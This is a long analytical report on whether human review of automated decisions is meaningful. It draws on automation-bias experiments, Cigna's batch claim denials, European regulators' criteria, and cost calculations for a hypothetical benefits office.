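Later work suggests that agreement with a wrong answer isn't always due to automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who didn't see it still gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). A difficult case can mislead the doctor and the software in the same way, and then the doctor's review adds little protection even if she thinks independently.

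*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, and the studies that found the bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used online workers with little reason to be careful. The hiring percentages may therefore not apply to experienced staff, but the mammography experiment shows that expertise doesn't remove the bias.

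### Why reviewers miss errors

Researchers usually give five explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Anchoring means that people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. All the patients were equally sensitive, and the physicians received feedback that could have shown them this, but they struggled to learn it in both experiments. This is good evidence that people can keep believing a label despite contrary facts, which matters to a claimant already labelled "overpaid" when a reviewer opens the file.

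Rare errors should be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct results has little reason to doubt the next one. If one flag in a hundred were wrong, a caseworker reviewing 100 flags a month would see about one error a month. The EDPS quotes a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that organisations automate work because a machine does it better, then give a person the "impossible task" of monitoring the machine. The argument is convincing, but the medical experiments described above can't test it, because researchers made 30% to 50% of the suggestions wrong to get enough errors to study.

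The evidence on workload comes mainly from real organisations. Staff at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. They rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had faults serious enough to rule out a judgment. In the experiment, law students working without the software caught 73% of such faults, but they had up to ten minutes and a checklist, so the comparison doesn't show how much time alone mattered. The EDPS points out that Robodebt staff also had targets that put the number of debt notices above their accuracy.

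There is somewhat better evidence that reviewers miss errors because they lack information. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. In the Los Angeles experiment, the software improved accuracy most clearly on requirements that took a long search through the documents, where it quoted the relevant passage. Reviewers may also not know how their own past decisions turned out. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that nobody told them which decisions had turned out well.

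The clearest experimental finding is that reviewers correct fewer errors when a correction takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this result from a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. Pressure from managers can also deter corrections. Poland's employment service used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups, and advisers could change the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

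A record format can unintentionally make overriding the software more work than agreeing with it. If the benefits office asked for a reason only for overrides, as Solozobov's override rule does, a caseworker could finish sooner by confirming every flag. This is another argument for requiring a reason for confirmations too.

### What helps, and by how much

Showing doctors how far to trust each AI suggestion improved their diagnostic scores in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which were wrong in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each suggestion. The researchers had calculated the ratings from the judgments of three other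 AI models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9.

The true effect could therefore be quite small, and the trial doesn't show which cues helped. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error. If all of them had been trained on the same faulty wage data, they might mark a wrong match green.

A common proposal is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the system's output. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. The software clearly helped, but no comparison group saw the AI's answer first, so these figures can't show whether the order made a difference.

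The table compares the measures tested in these studies.

| Measure | Who took part | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ratings and traffic-light colours | 72 physicians | Scores 7.6 points higher | Several cues tested together |
| Quotations from the file beside each answer | 66 law students | 5.3 points more accurate than without software | No group saw answers without quotations |
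| A judgment before the AI's answer appears | Clinicians making 1,300 assessments | 384 errors corrected, 46 correct answers lost | No group saw the AI's answer first |
| General training in AI | 44 physicians | Planted errors still lowered scores by 14 points | No untrained group |
| A warning that the software may discriminate | 1,411 professionals | No difference in how often they followed it | Low reliance on both versions |
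| A test of unconscious racial bias beforehand | 528 online participants | Shifts of about 13% in some choices | No single comparison was statistically significant |

Explanations have a mixed record of helping reviewers catch errors. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictitious patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Reviewers can check a quotation from the file against the original document, whereas a fluent explanation may only make the answer sound more plausible. Being able to check quotations is probably why the Los Angeles design worked, but nobody has yet tested it there against the same software without them.

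None of these trials isolates the effect of training people on known errors. The course in Pakistan taught doctors about AI in general and didn't necessarily show them the particular mistakes they would meet. The benefits office could train caseworkers on known errors by giving them old files from its own audits in which the match later proved wrong.

The office could also try having the caseworker judge the match before her screen shows the flag. She would see the claim and the wage record side by side and answer whether they belong to the same person. This would reduce anchoring but not eliminate it, because she would still know that something had prompted the review.

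### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

A reviewer helps only if her corrections do more good than harm. This becomes harder as the system improves, and some medical diagnosis systems already do better than many of the doctors who might review them.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study published in *Science* in October 2026. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system gave the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

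Hospitals normally give the hardest cases to specialists or teams, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) points out in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, and the physicians in the study were generalists. That objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 points. More importantly here, the study compared the system with physicians and did not have physicians review its answers. Simulated cases also don't test the review of live decisions, in which the patient may be frightened or the notes wrong, and a mistake has consequences. The simulation did not establish patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

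How much review helps depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office catches half of the wrong flags and mistakenly clears 5% of the correct ones.

| | Today's software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags among 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong flags she catches | 50 | 5 |
| Correct flags she clears by mistake | 20 | About 25 |
| Errors without review | 100 | 10 |
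| Errors after review | 70 | About 30 |

With the improved software, her review triples the number of errors. It may still be worthwhile, because the errors aren't equally serious. She saves five people from losing money they are owed but lets about 25 overpayments continue, which the office could try to recover later. If the office regards a wrongful stop as more than five times as harmful as a missed overpayment, it should keep the review.

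Doctors sometimes override an AI and reach a wrong diagnosis. In the ear study, clinicians rejected the AI's answer in 104 assessments, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of them, though the AI may also have been wrong in some of the other 71. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners looking for a disease of the gullet disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

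A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was more accurate. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

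The Los Angeles experiment is a partial exception. The software was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, but students who used it were more accurate than the software on six of them, by one to three percentage points. The researchers did not show that these margins were statistically significant. Still, the result is plausible because the students could check a quotation much faster than they could find one themselves. Reviewers who are less accurate than the software may still be useful if they make different mistakes and can check its answers quickly.

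### Green's critique and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt doubtful software on the grounds that a person will catch its errors, and later blame that person for missing them. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, then submit both to public scrutiny.

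The second part of his argument has held up well. In 2025, the EDPS similarly warned against treating oversight as a safety net for defective systems. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. The provider relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many had neither the time nor enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

His claim about people's abilities now looks too general, since the law students and the Danish recruiters both improved on the software's output. But those cases are consistent with his proposal, because he wanted agencies to provide this kind of evidence before relying on review.

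Defenders of human review also say that accuracy on a fixed file is too narrow a measure, because a reviewer can hear from the person affected, who may explain that she has never worked for the employer in the wage record. The hiring, lending and debt experiments didn't test this benefit, since none of them let reviewers contact anyone. The benefit also depends on timing, because a caseworker who confirms a flag before the claimant knows about it does so without hearing from her. The court staff in Los Angeles usually don't hear from anyone either.

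A reviewer may also notice facts outside the data. The professionals in Gaudeul's interviews saw this as their main contribution and thought they were better than software at assessing a candidate's situation. Their belief doesn't prove that they were, and the experiment gave them no additional facts to use. HMRC's 2024 pilot provides better evidence, because experienced staff removed 12% of the matches after looking at payroll records. Software can do part of that check too, as HMRC later showed when it reinstated payments automatically. People have a more lasting advantage with facts that no database contains, such as a payslip in a drawer or a mistake that only the claimant can explain.

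The last reply is that a person can carry responsibility for a decision and software can't. This is mainly a moral and legal argument, and accuracy figures can't settle it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which is a little evidence that responsibility also affects performance. But holding a reviewer responsible is fair only if she had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. A caseworker who had two minutes and a screen that didn't show the employer's name could not reasonably answer for a wrong match, and naming her in the record would mostly protect the managers who designed her job.

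## How can an organisation show that a human review was real?

A reviewer's name in a file shows only that someone completed the review step. Uber's rule that two employees must agree did not satisfy the Amsterdam appeal court in 2023. European regulators have since described what a real review requires, and meeting most of their conditions produces evidence that an auditor can check.

### Five conditions and the records that test them

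The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) is a self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS warns against using it as a formal compliance test. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025) is a consultation draft. The final guidance followed that July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated* (2025). Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, covers similar ground in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The three authorities broadly agree on five conditions, though they use different headings.

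The first is authority, meaning the reviewer can change the result in practice as well as on paper. The Dutch authority gives the example of a manager who sees that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but was never told how to correct the system. The EDPS also wants reviewers to be able to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a general fault.

A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the software. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on known failures and regularly testing them on cases they decide without the system's help.

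Reviewers also need information that the software may lack. The Dutch authority notes that an algorithm can treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person's address is actually protected. A reviewer who can't look beyond the software's data or contact the person is unlikely to discover this.

A reviewer needs enough time to read the material. The AEPD calculates that someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in an eight-hour day has to read about 21 pages a minute. The review must also take place before the decision affects the person.

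The last condition is that the reviewer is free from pressure to agree. In one Dutch example, a company that assesses insurance claims tells its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

The table pairs each condition with records that the benefits office could keep.

| Condition | Record that supports it | Record that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The caseworker's permissions on that date, and past reversals that took effect | Reversals that a manager or the software routinely undid |
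| Competence | Training on old mismatches, and good results on cases with known answers | Results no better than guessing |
| Information | A log showing that she opened the wage record before deciding | A confirmation with no file opened |
| Time | The number of cases per shift and the staff hours available | More cases than anyone could read in those hours |
| Independence | Written targets that do not reward agreement, and appraisals of staff who reversed flags | A warning or lost bonus after justified reversals |

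A single record from the right-hand column can be enough to show that a review was a formality, but a full set from the middle column shows mainly that the caseworker was able to review the case properly. She could still have confirmed every flag out of habit, so the office also needs evidence of what she did and how well she did it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute over such evidence concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

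Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares each treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for denial. A doctor then signs the denials electronically in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but he defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

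One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer finally read the medical record and overturned the denial, seven months after the test. Few denials would have got that far, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

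Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx sped up payment for routine screenings and couldn't deny anyone care, because the review came after the treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In a later statement quoted by Hilton (2025) in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company added that most patients pay nothing extra even after a denial and that PxDx uses neither AI nor an algorithm. Cigna (2025) repeated in court that PxDx is not an "algorithm". Whether PxDx counts as AI or an algorithm matters little here, because a doctor can rubber-stamp a simple list as easily as an AI model's output.

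Members of Cigna's plans sued the company in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it met this promise because its doctors controlled PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that the plan did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and he let some plaintiffs proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to them.

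Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Hilton reported that three plaintiffs also lost standing to sue over PxDx because they had no evidence to rebut a Cigna medical officer's sworn statement that their claims had never gone through it. Patients could hardly have had such evidence, since a denial letter with a doctor's signature doesn't show how long the doctor looked at the claim or whether PxDx had selected it.

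At this stage, the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had skipped their reviews. According to a joint filing of August 2026 in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class. They were also sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut.

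### What timing data can establish

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, Cigna's doctors could have read at most 1,200 files in that time, or 0.4% of the total. If Cigna's records counted all the time the doctors spent on the claims, at least 99.6% of them did not get an individual five-minute review.

When an insurer's doctors approve a list of diagnoses instead of reading each patient's file, they review only a rule and can't notice that it doesn't fit a particular patient. The insurer could argue that the doctors did their thinking when they approved the list. The list may be medically sound, and reviewing it once takes far less work than reading 300,000 files, but an organisation that works this way should describe the individual decisions as automated and check whether the law and its own contracts allow that.

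An auditor can often estimate whether a reviewer had enough time for each case without measuring anyone's clicks. One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, according to ProPublica. Reviewing each claim for five minutes would have taken about 10,000 hours, while a full-time employee works roughly 340 hours in two months.

A short review time is much stronger evidence of a careless review than a long one is of a careful review. A caseworker at the benefits office who keeps a file open for ten minutes may be comparing addresses or taking a break. A quick review can also be real, because it takes only seconds to spot two different birth dates. The office could time a few careful caseworkers on sample files and re-examine any batch that someone finished much faster. It should not make those times a fixed minimum, since staff who know the minimum can wait before they press "confirm".

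The order of events is often more informative than how long the review took. If the log shows that the caseworker confirmed a flag at 14:02 but first opened the wage record at 14:05, she can't have based her decision on that record unless she had seen it somewhere else.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the system's output, is easy to calculate and appears in much of the guidance, but by itself it is weak evidence of the quality of the review. In the benefits office, 100 of the 500 monthly flags are wrong. One caseworker reviewing all 500 might reverse 40 of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 20 of the correct ones. Another might reverse 60 at random without reading the files and have the same override rate of 12%.

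| | Caseworker who reads the files | Caseworker who reverses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flags reversed | 60 | 60 |
| Override rate | 12% | 12% |
| Wrong flags corrected | 40 | About 12 |
| Correct flags reversed by mistake | 20 | About 48 |
| Wrong flags that become binding | 60 | About 88 |
| Errors after review | 80 | About 136 |

Without review there would be 100 errors. The first caseworker reduces that number and the second increases it, but a manager who sees only the override rate would rate them equally. An override target would make this worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to reverse flags without reading them.

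A very low override rate is just as ambiguous. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the software too readily, or the software may have been right nearly every time. DLA Piper makes the same point about systems with almost no overrides, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority treats the rate only as a starting point for further investigation. A high rate isn't reassuring either. If a system needs frequent correction to avoid harm, the EDPS advises organisations not to use it until they have fixed the underlying problem.

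The rate becomes more useful once an audit has estimated how many flags are wrong. A reviewer can't correct more wrong flags than she reverses in total, so:

highest possible share of errors caught = override rate ÷ share of flags that are wrong

If 20% of flags are wrong and the caseworker overrides 12% of all flags, she has caught at most 60% of the errors. If she overrides only 2%, she has caught at most 10%, and the office would know without further testing that its review was failing. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the caseworker who overrides 12% of flags at random has the same 60% limit but catches only 12% of the errors.

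### Slipping known errors into the queue

The office can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by adding cases it knows are wrong to their queue. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes as a model for other kinds of oversight. The software shows a fictional threat item at unpredictable moments during X-ray screening, then immediately notifies the screener whether she caught it. The Dutch authority calls a similar test for decision reviewers "mystery shopping".

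Suppose the benefits office adds 100 wrong flags over several months and the caseworkers catch 40. The estimated catch rate is 40%, and the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10

The true catch rate for errors of this kind is therefore probably between 30% and 50%. That is precise enough to distinguish caseworkers who read the files from people who reverse 12% of flags at random. Random reversals would catch about 12 of the 100. Results for one person are much less precise. If five caseworkers each received 20 of the planted cases, the margin of error for each would be about 21 points, so the office shouldn't rank its staff on one round of results.

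The office also has to plant correct flags. Otherwise a caseworker who reversed every flag would score 100% while letting every overpayment continue.

The greatest danger is that a planted case affects a real person. The office should never put a false wage record into a live claim, because a caseworker who missed it would stop a real claimant's payment. It can instead copy old files in which the match later proved wrong, change the names and other identifying details, and give each copy a case number from a reserved series. Someone outside the caseworkers' team keeps the list of planted cases. The payment and mailing systems reject any instruction with one of the reserved numbers, and a daily comparison with the bank's file confirms that none got through. Staff must remove the planted cases from official statistics and any data used to retrain the software. The EDPS supports such tests only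 where they don't affect individuals or impair the reviewers' work. A hundred extra files at five minutes each would take about eight hours, so the office should add staff time for them instead of making real claimants wait.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases. An invented claimant may have no earlier letters on file and may not answer the telephone, and caseworkers talk to each other. If they look harder at cases they suspect are tests, the catch rate will overstate how often they catch errors in real cases. The office can make planted cases harder to spot by copying real files and having a colleague ready to answer calls and supply a payslip. After each round, it can ask caseworkers which cases they thought were planted. If they guess much better than chance, it should discard the result.

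Planted errors can also make reviewers more alert, which is one reason airports use them. That benefits claimants, but it means the measured rate may not hold once the tests stop. The office can also plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. HMRC could not have planted cases to test for the longer search period until someone noticed that the period had changed.

### Second reviewers, samples and written reasons

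In a blind second review, two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. The EDPS contrasts this with a sequential check, in which the second person knows the first decision and may be influenced by it.

Suppose two caseworkers each catch 40% of the wrong flags and mistakenly reverse 5% of the correct ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one of them would object to 64 of the 100 wrong flags, but both would confirm the other 36. A third person would have to settle the 86 flags they disagreed about, 48 wrong and 38 correct. The real number of wrong flags that both confirm would probably be higher than 36, because they see the same wage record on the same screen and the same details can mislead them both.

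A sampled re-review catches some of those shared errors if it uses evidence from outside the file, as the office's random audit does. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate, which would be 50 flags a month here, and recommends including different kinds of outcome. The office should therefore sample reversed flags as well as confirmed ones. A sample of confirmed flags alone shows how many wrong flags the caseworkers confirmed, but not how many correct ones they reversed.

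The EDPS also points out that sampling normally happens after the decision has taken effect, and that it doesn't help people outside the sample. The benefits office could reduce the first problem by re-examining its sample between the confirmation and the payment run.

Written reasons cover every case and can reveal when a caseworker copies wording or never mentions the evidence. The table compares the methods, assuming that a review or a written reason takes five minutes and a re-review with outside evidence takes an hour.

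| Method | What it detects best | What it can miss | Monthly cost in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 planted errors | The share of known kinds of error that reviewers catch | Kinds of error nobody has thought of | About 8 hours, plus preparing the cases |
| Blind second review of all 500 flags | Lapses by one caseworker, and inconsistent standards | Faulty data that mislead both | About 42 hours, plus settling disagreements |
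| Re-review of 50 random flags with outside evidence | Wrong results, including those caused by faulty data | Rare errors, and individual errors outside the sample | About 50 hours |
| Written reasons for all 500 flags | Skipped questions and copied wording | Reasons that sound right but are untrue | About 42 hours, plus reading a sample |

If the office could run only one of these checks, it should choose the re-review with outside evidence, because wrong matches are the office's main problem and the other methods depend largely on what the screen shows. Blind second review is worth the extra work for decisions that are hard to undo, such as closing a claim. For decisions with legal effects, the EDPS recommends independent review by more than one person and a set procedure for resolving disagreements.

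### Monitoring the reviewers

Most of this evidence comes from monitoring staff, and an employer can use the same data to push them to work faster. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, according to ProPublica. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that the company also tracked the minutes its doctors spent on coverage decisions. One of those doctors, Debby Day, found errors in files nurses had prepared, such as the wrong body part or the wrong disease. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed the epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file and avoided an almost certain denial. She said her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job.

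On her account, Cigna had timing records that could have shown that careful review takes longer, but used them as a reason to discipline the reviewer. Whether timing data protect claimants therefore depends on who sees the data and what they do with them.

Monitoring can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the system. The handbook for Poland's jobseeker-profiling software told employment advisers that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it", according to research that the Dutch Data Protection Authority cites. Advisers rarely overrode the software. The log was meant to make them accountable for their corrections, but they did not have to explain why they accepted a wrong profile.

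The benefits office can avoid that imbalance by checking confirmations as strictly as reversals. It can also report timing data only for the whole team, keep the data out of pay and appraisal decisions, and use them mainly to set a maximum number of cases per shift, which the EDPS recommends. When a reviewer misses a planted error, the office should first ask whether the screen, the workload or the training caused it.

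Team figures can hide a caseworker who confirms everything unread, which harms the claimants whose files she handles. The Dutch authority says that reviewers shouldn't be punished for a mistake, but that wrong decisions may still have consequences for them. A workable compromise is to let an auditor outside the caseworkers' line of management see individual results, and to act on them only when several rounds of tests show the same pattern. The caseworker should also see her own results and have a chance to explain them before anyone decides that she wasn't reading the files.

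## How should an organisation choose which steps run without a person?

Checking that reviews are real takes staff time, and the benefits office doesn't have enough to do it at every step. It has to decide which steps benefit enough from a person's review to justify that time.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

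| Function | In the benefits office | Degree of automation today |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Taking in claims, fetching wage data | Partial, since a clerk enters the claimant's details |
| Analysing it | Matching records, scoring claims | Full |
| Choosing | Recommending a stop, confirming it | Software recommends, a caseworker confirms |
| Acting | Stopping the payment, sending the letter | Full, once the caseworker has confirmed |

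After intake, people take part in only one of the four functions. The office could also assign someone to the analysis, for example to compare addresses before a match counts. HMRC did this with its payroll check in the 2024 pilot, and automated more of the analysis when it moved the check to the end of the process.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effect on the people who work with it, and second by the software's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They put the effect on workers first because automation changes their work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a caseworker who hasn't matched records by hand for two years may no longer recognise a bad match. This order suits a cockpit, where the pilot shares the consequences of a mistake. In the benefits office the claimant bears them, so the consequences of mistakes should probably come first.

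### Six criteria, and what to do when they conflict

Most rules and programmes for automated decisions rely on some mix of six criteria.

| Criterion | A reason to automate | A reason to have a person decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Staff can undo the step before it affects anyone | A correction would come after the claimant has lost her flat |
| Severity | A mistake costs a telephone call | A mistake costs a month's rent |
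| Discretion | The rule is a fixed income limit | The rule asks whether repayment would cause hardship |
| Detectability | The bank rejects a wrong account number at once | A wrong wage record looks like any other |
| Speed | Waiting does harm | A day's delay costs little |
| Effect on the person | She gets what she asked for | She loses something she has |

The law settles some of these choices in advance, as German law does for decisions that involve discretion. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets companies test AI products under temporary relief from particular state rules. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer would do more harm and the harm would be harder to undo. It doesn't rule out any use permanently, but it requires more evidence for riskier ones.

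The need to act quickly often conflicts with the need to avoid serious mistakes. Suppose someone changes a claimant's bank details at 11 p.m. from an unfamiliar device, and the payment run starts at midnight. If a thief made the change, the money will be gone by morning, so the software should stop the payment immediately. But if the claimant has switched banks, an automatic stop could leave her unable to pay her rent.

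Giving the software a smaller action would help more here than ranking the two criteria. For example, it could hold that one payment until noon, and an employee could telephone the claimant in the morning. The hold should expire unless the employee renews it. Otherwise, if everyone forgot about the hold, the payment would stay stopped without anyone having decided to stop it.

A decision in the claimant's favour can also be hard to reverse. If software wrongly restores a payment, the claimant may have spent the money by the time the office asks for it back. Automating favourable decisions is much safer for claimants if the office doesn't reclaim money it paid by mistake.

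### A cost test for reviewing every case

The criteria indicate whether a step is better suited to human review or automation, but not whether a review is worthwhile. To judge that, the office can compare the harm a review prevents with the harm and expense it adds. The values below are invented for illustration, with money in the office's own currency.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
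| p | Share of flags that are wrong | 0.2 |
| c | Share of wrong flags that the caseworker catches | 0.4 |
| H | Harm from one wrong stop | 2,000 |
| r | Share of right flags that she reverses by mistake | 0.05 |
| B | Loss from each right flag reversed | 300 |
| K | Cost of one review | 25 |

For an average flag, the review prevents harm worth p·c·H. It adds a loss of (1−p)·r·B from overpayments that continue by mistake, and the review itself costs K. It pays when:

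p·c·H > (1−p)·r·B + K

With these values, the two sides are:

0.2 × 0.4 × 2,000 = 160

0.8 × 0.05 × 300 + 25 = 37

The review saves 123 per flag, or 61,500 a month for 500 flags. It would break even at a catch rate of 37 ÷ (0.2 × 2,000), which is 9.25%.

This seemingly easy standard depends on the caseworker still reversing only 5% of the right flags. For the caseworker in the earlier example who reverses 12% of flags at random, the two sides are 48 and about 54, so her review loses more than it saves, even though she would seem to meet the standard.

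Review also becomes less worthwhile as the software makes fewer mistakes. If the other values stay the same, reviewing every flag is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 4.9% of flags are wrong.

### Comparing more than two options

The formula compares reviewing the flags with acting on all of them automatically. With these numbers, other options change the answer. Suppose the loss of 300 consists of three more monthly overpayments of 100 before the office's next check. The office could ignore the flags until then. It could also write to each claimant and wait a month before stopping any payments, as HMRC did from March 2026. Assume that four in five wrongly flagged claimants would reply with proof, and that letters and replies would cost 30 per flag.

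| Policy | Harm from wrong stops | Loss from continued overpayments | Staff and postage | Total per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every flagged payment | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Have a caseworker review each flag first | 240 | 12 | 25 | 277 |
| Ignore the flags | 0 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Write to the claimant and wait a month | 80 | 80 | 30 | 190 |

Reviewing the flags is much better than stopping every flagged payment, but worse than ignoring the flags. It would be better than ignoring them only if caseworkers caught more than about 49% of the wrong flags. Ignoring flags would probably get more expensive over time, as people learned that nobody followed up on them. Even so, showing that review is better than full automation doesn't show that an office should act on the flags at all.

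The letter does best here because the claimant knows whether the wages are theirs, but that result depends on the assumed reply rate. If only two in five wrongly flagged claimants answered, the harm from wrong stops would rise to 240 and the total to 350.

### When a sample is enough

Suppose the office's software also chooses the language for the 10,000 letters sent each month to confirm that a claim has arrived. It chooses the wrong language for 2% of them, and each mistake costs 15 for a telephone call and a second letter. Checking a letter costs 2, and checks catch 90% of the mistakes. Checks so rarely change a correct letter to the wrong language that the office can leave those errors out of the calculation.

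Checking a letter then costs 2 and prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 15 = 0.27 in harm. Checking every letter would cost 20,000 a month and prevent 2,700 in harm.

Checking a random sample of 200 letters would cost 400. It would correct very few mistakes, but the office could see whether the software was still working as expected. The sample would normally contain about four wrong letters. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 20%, it would contain about 40, and the office could switch the software off.

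Whether a person should check each letter depends on what the letter does. If it also set a deadline for sending evidence, a claimant who couldn't read it might lose her benefit. Checking every letter would be worthwhile if a mistake cost more than about 111.

### Objections to the cost test

One objection is that people have rights that don't depend on a calculation. If the law entitles a claimant to a hearing, the office must hear her even when the hearing costs more than it is expected to save. The test can therefore only help the office choose among lawful options. It is still useful for that, because staff can't work on appeals while they are checking harmless letters.

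Deciding whether to review flagged payments puts an implicit price on a missed rent payment, even though some people would object to pricing one. With the values above, an office that dropped the review and stopped every flagged payment would in effect be valuing a wrong stop at less than about 460. Stating the figure lets claimants and their advisers dispute it, as they should be able to, because an office may count only the money it has to repay and leave out the eviction.

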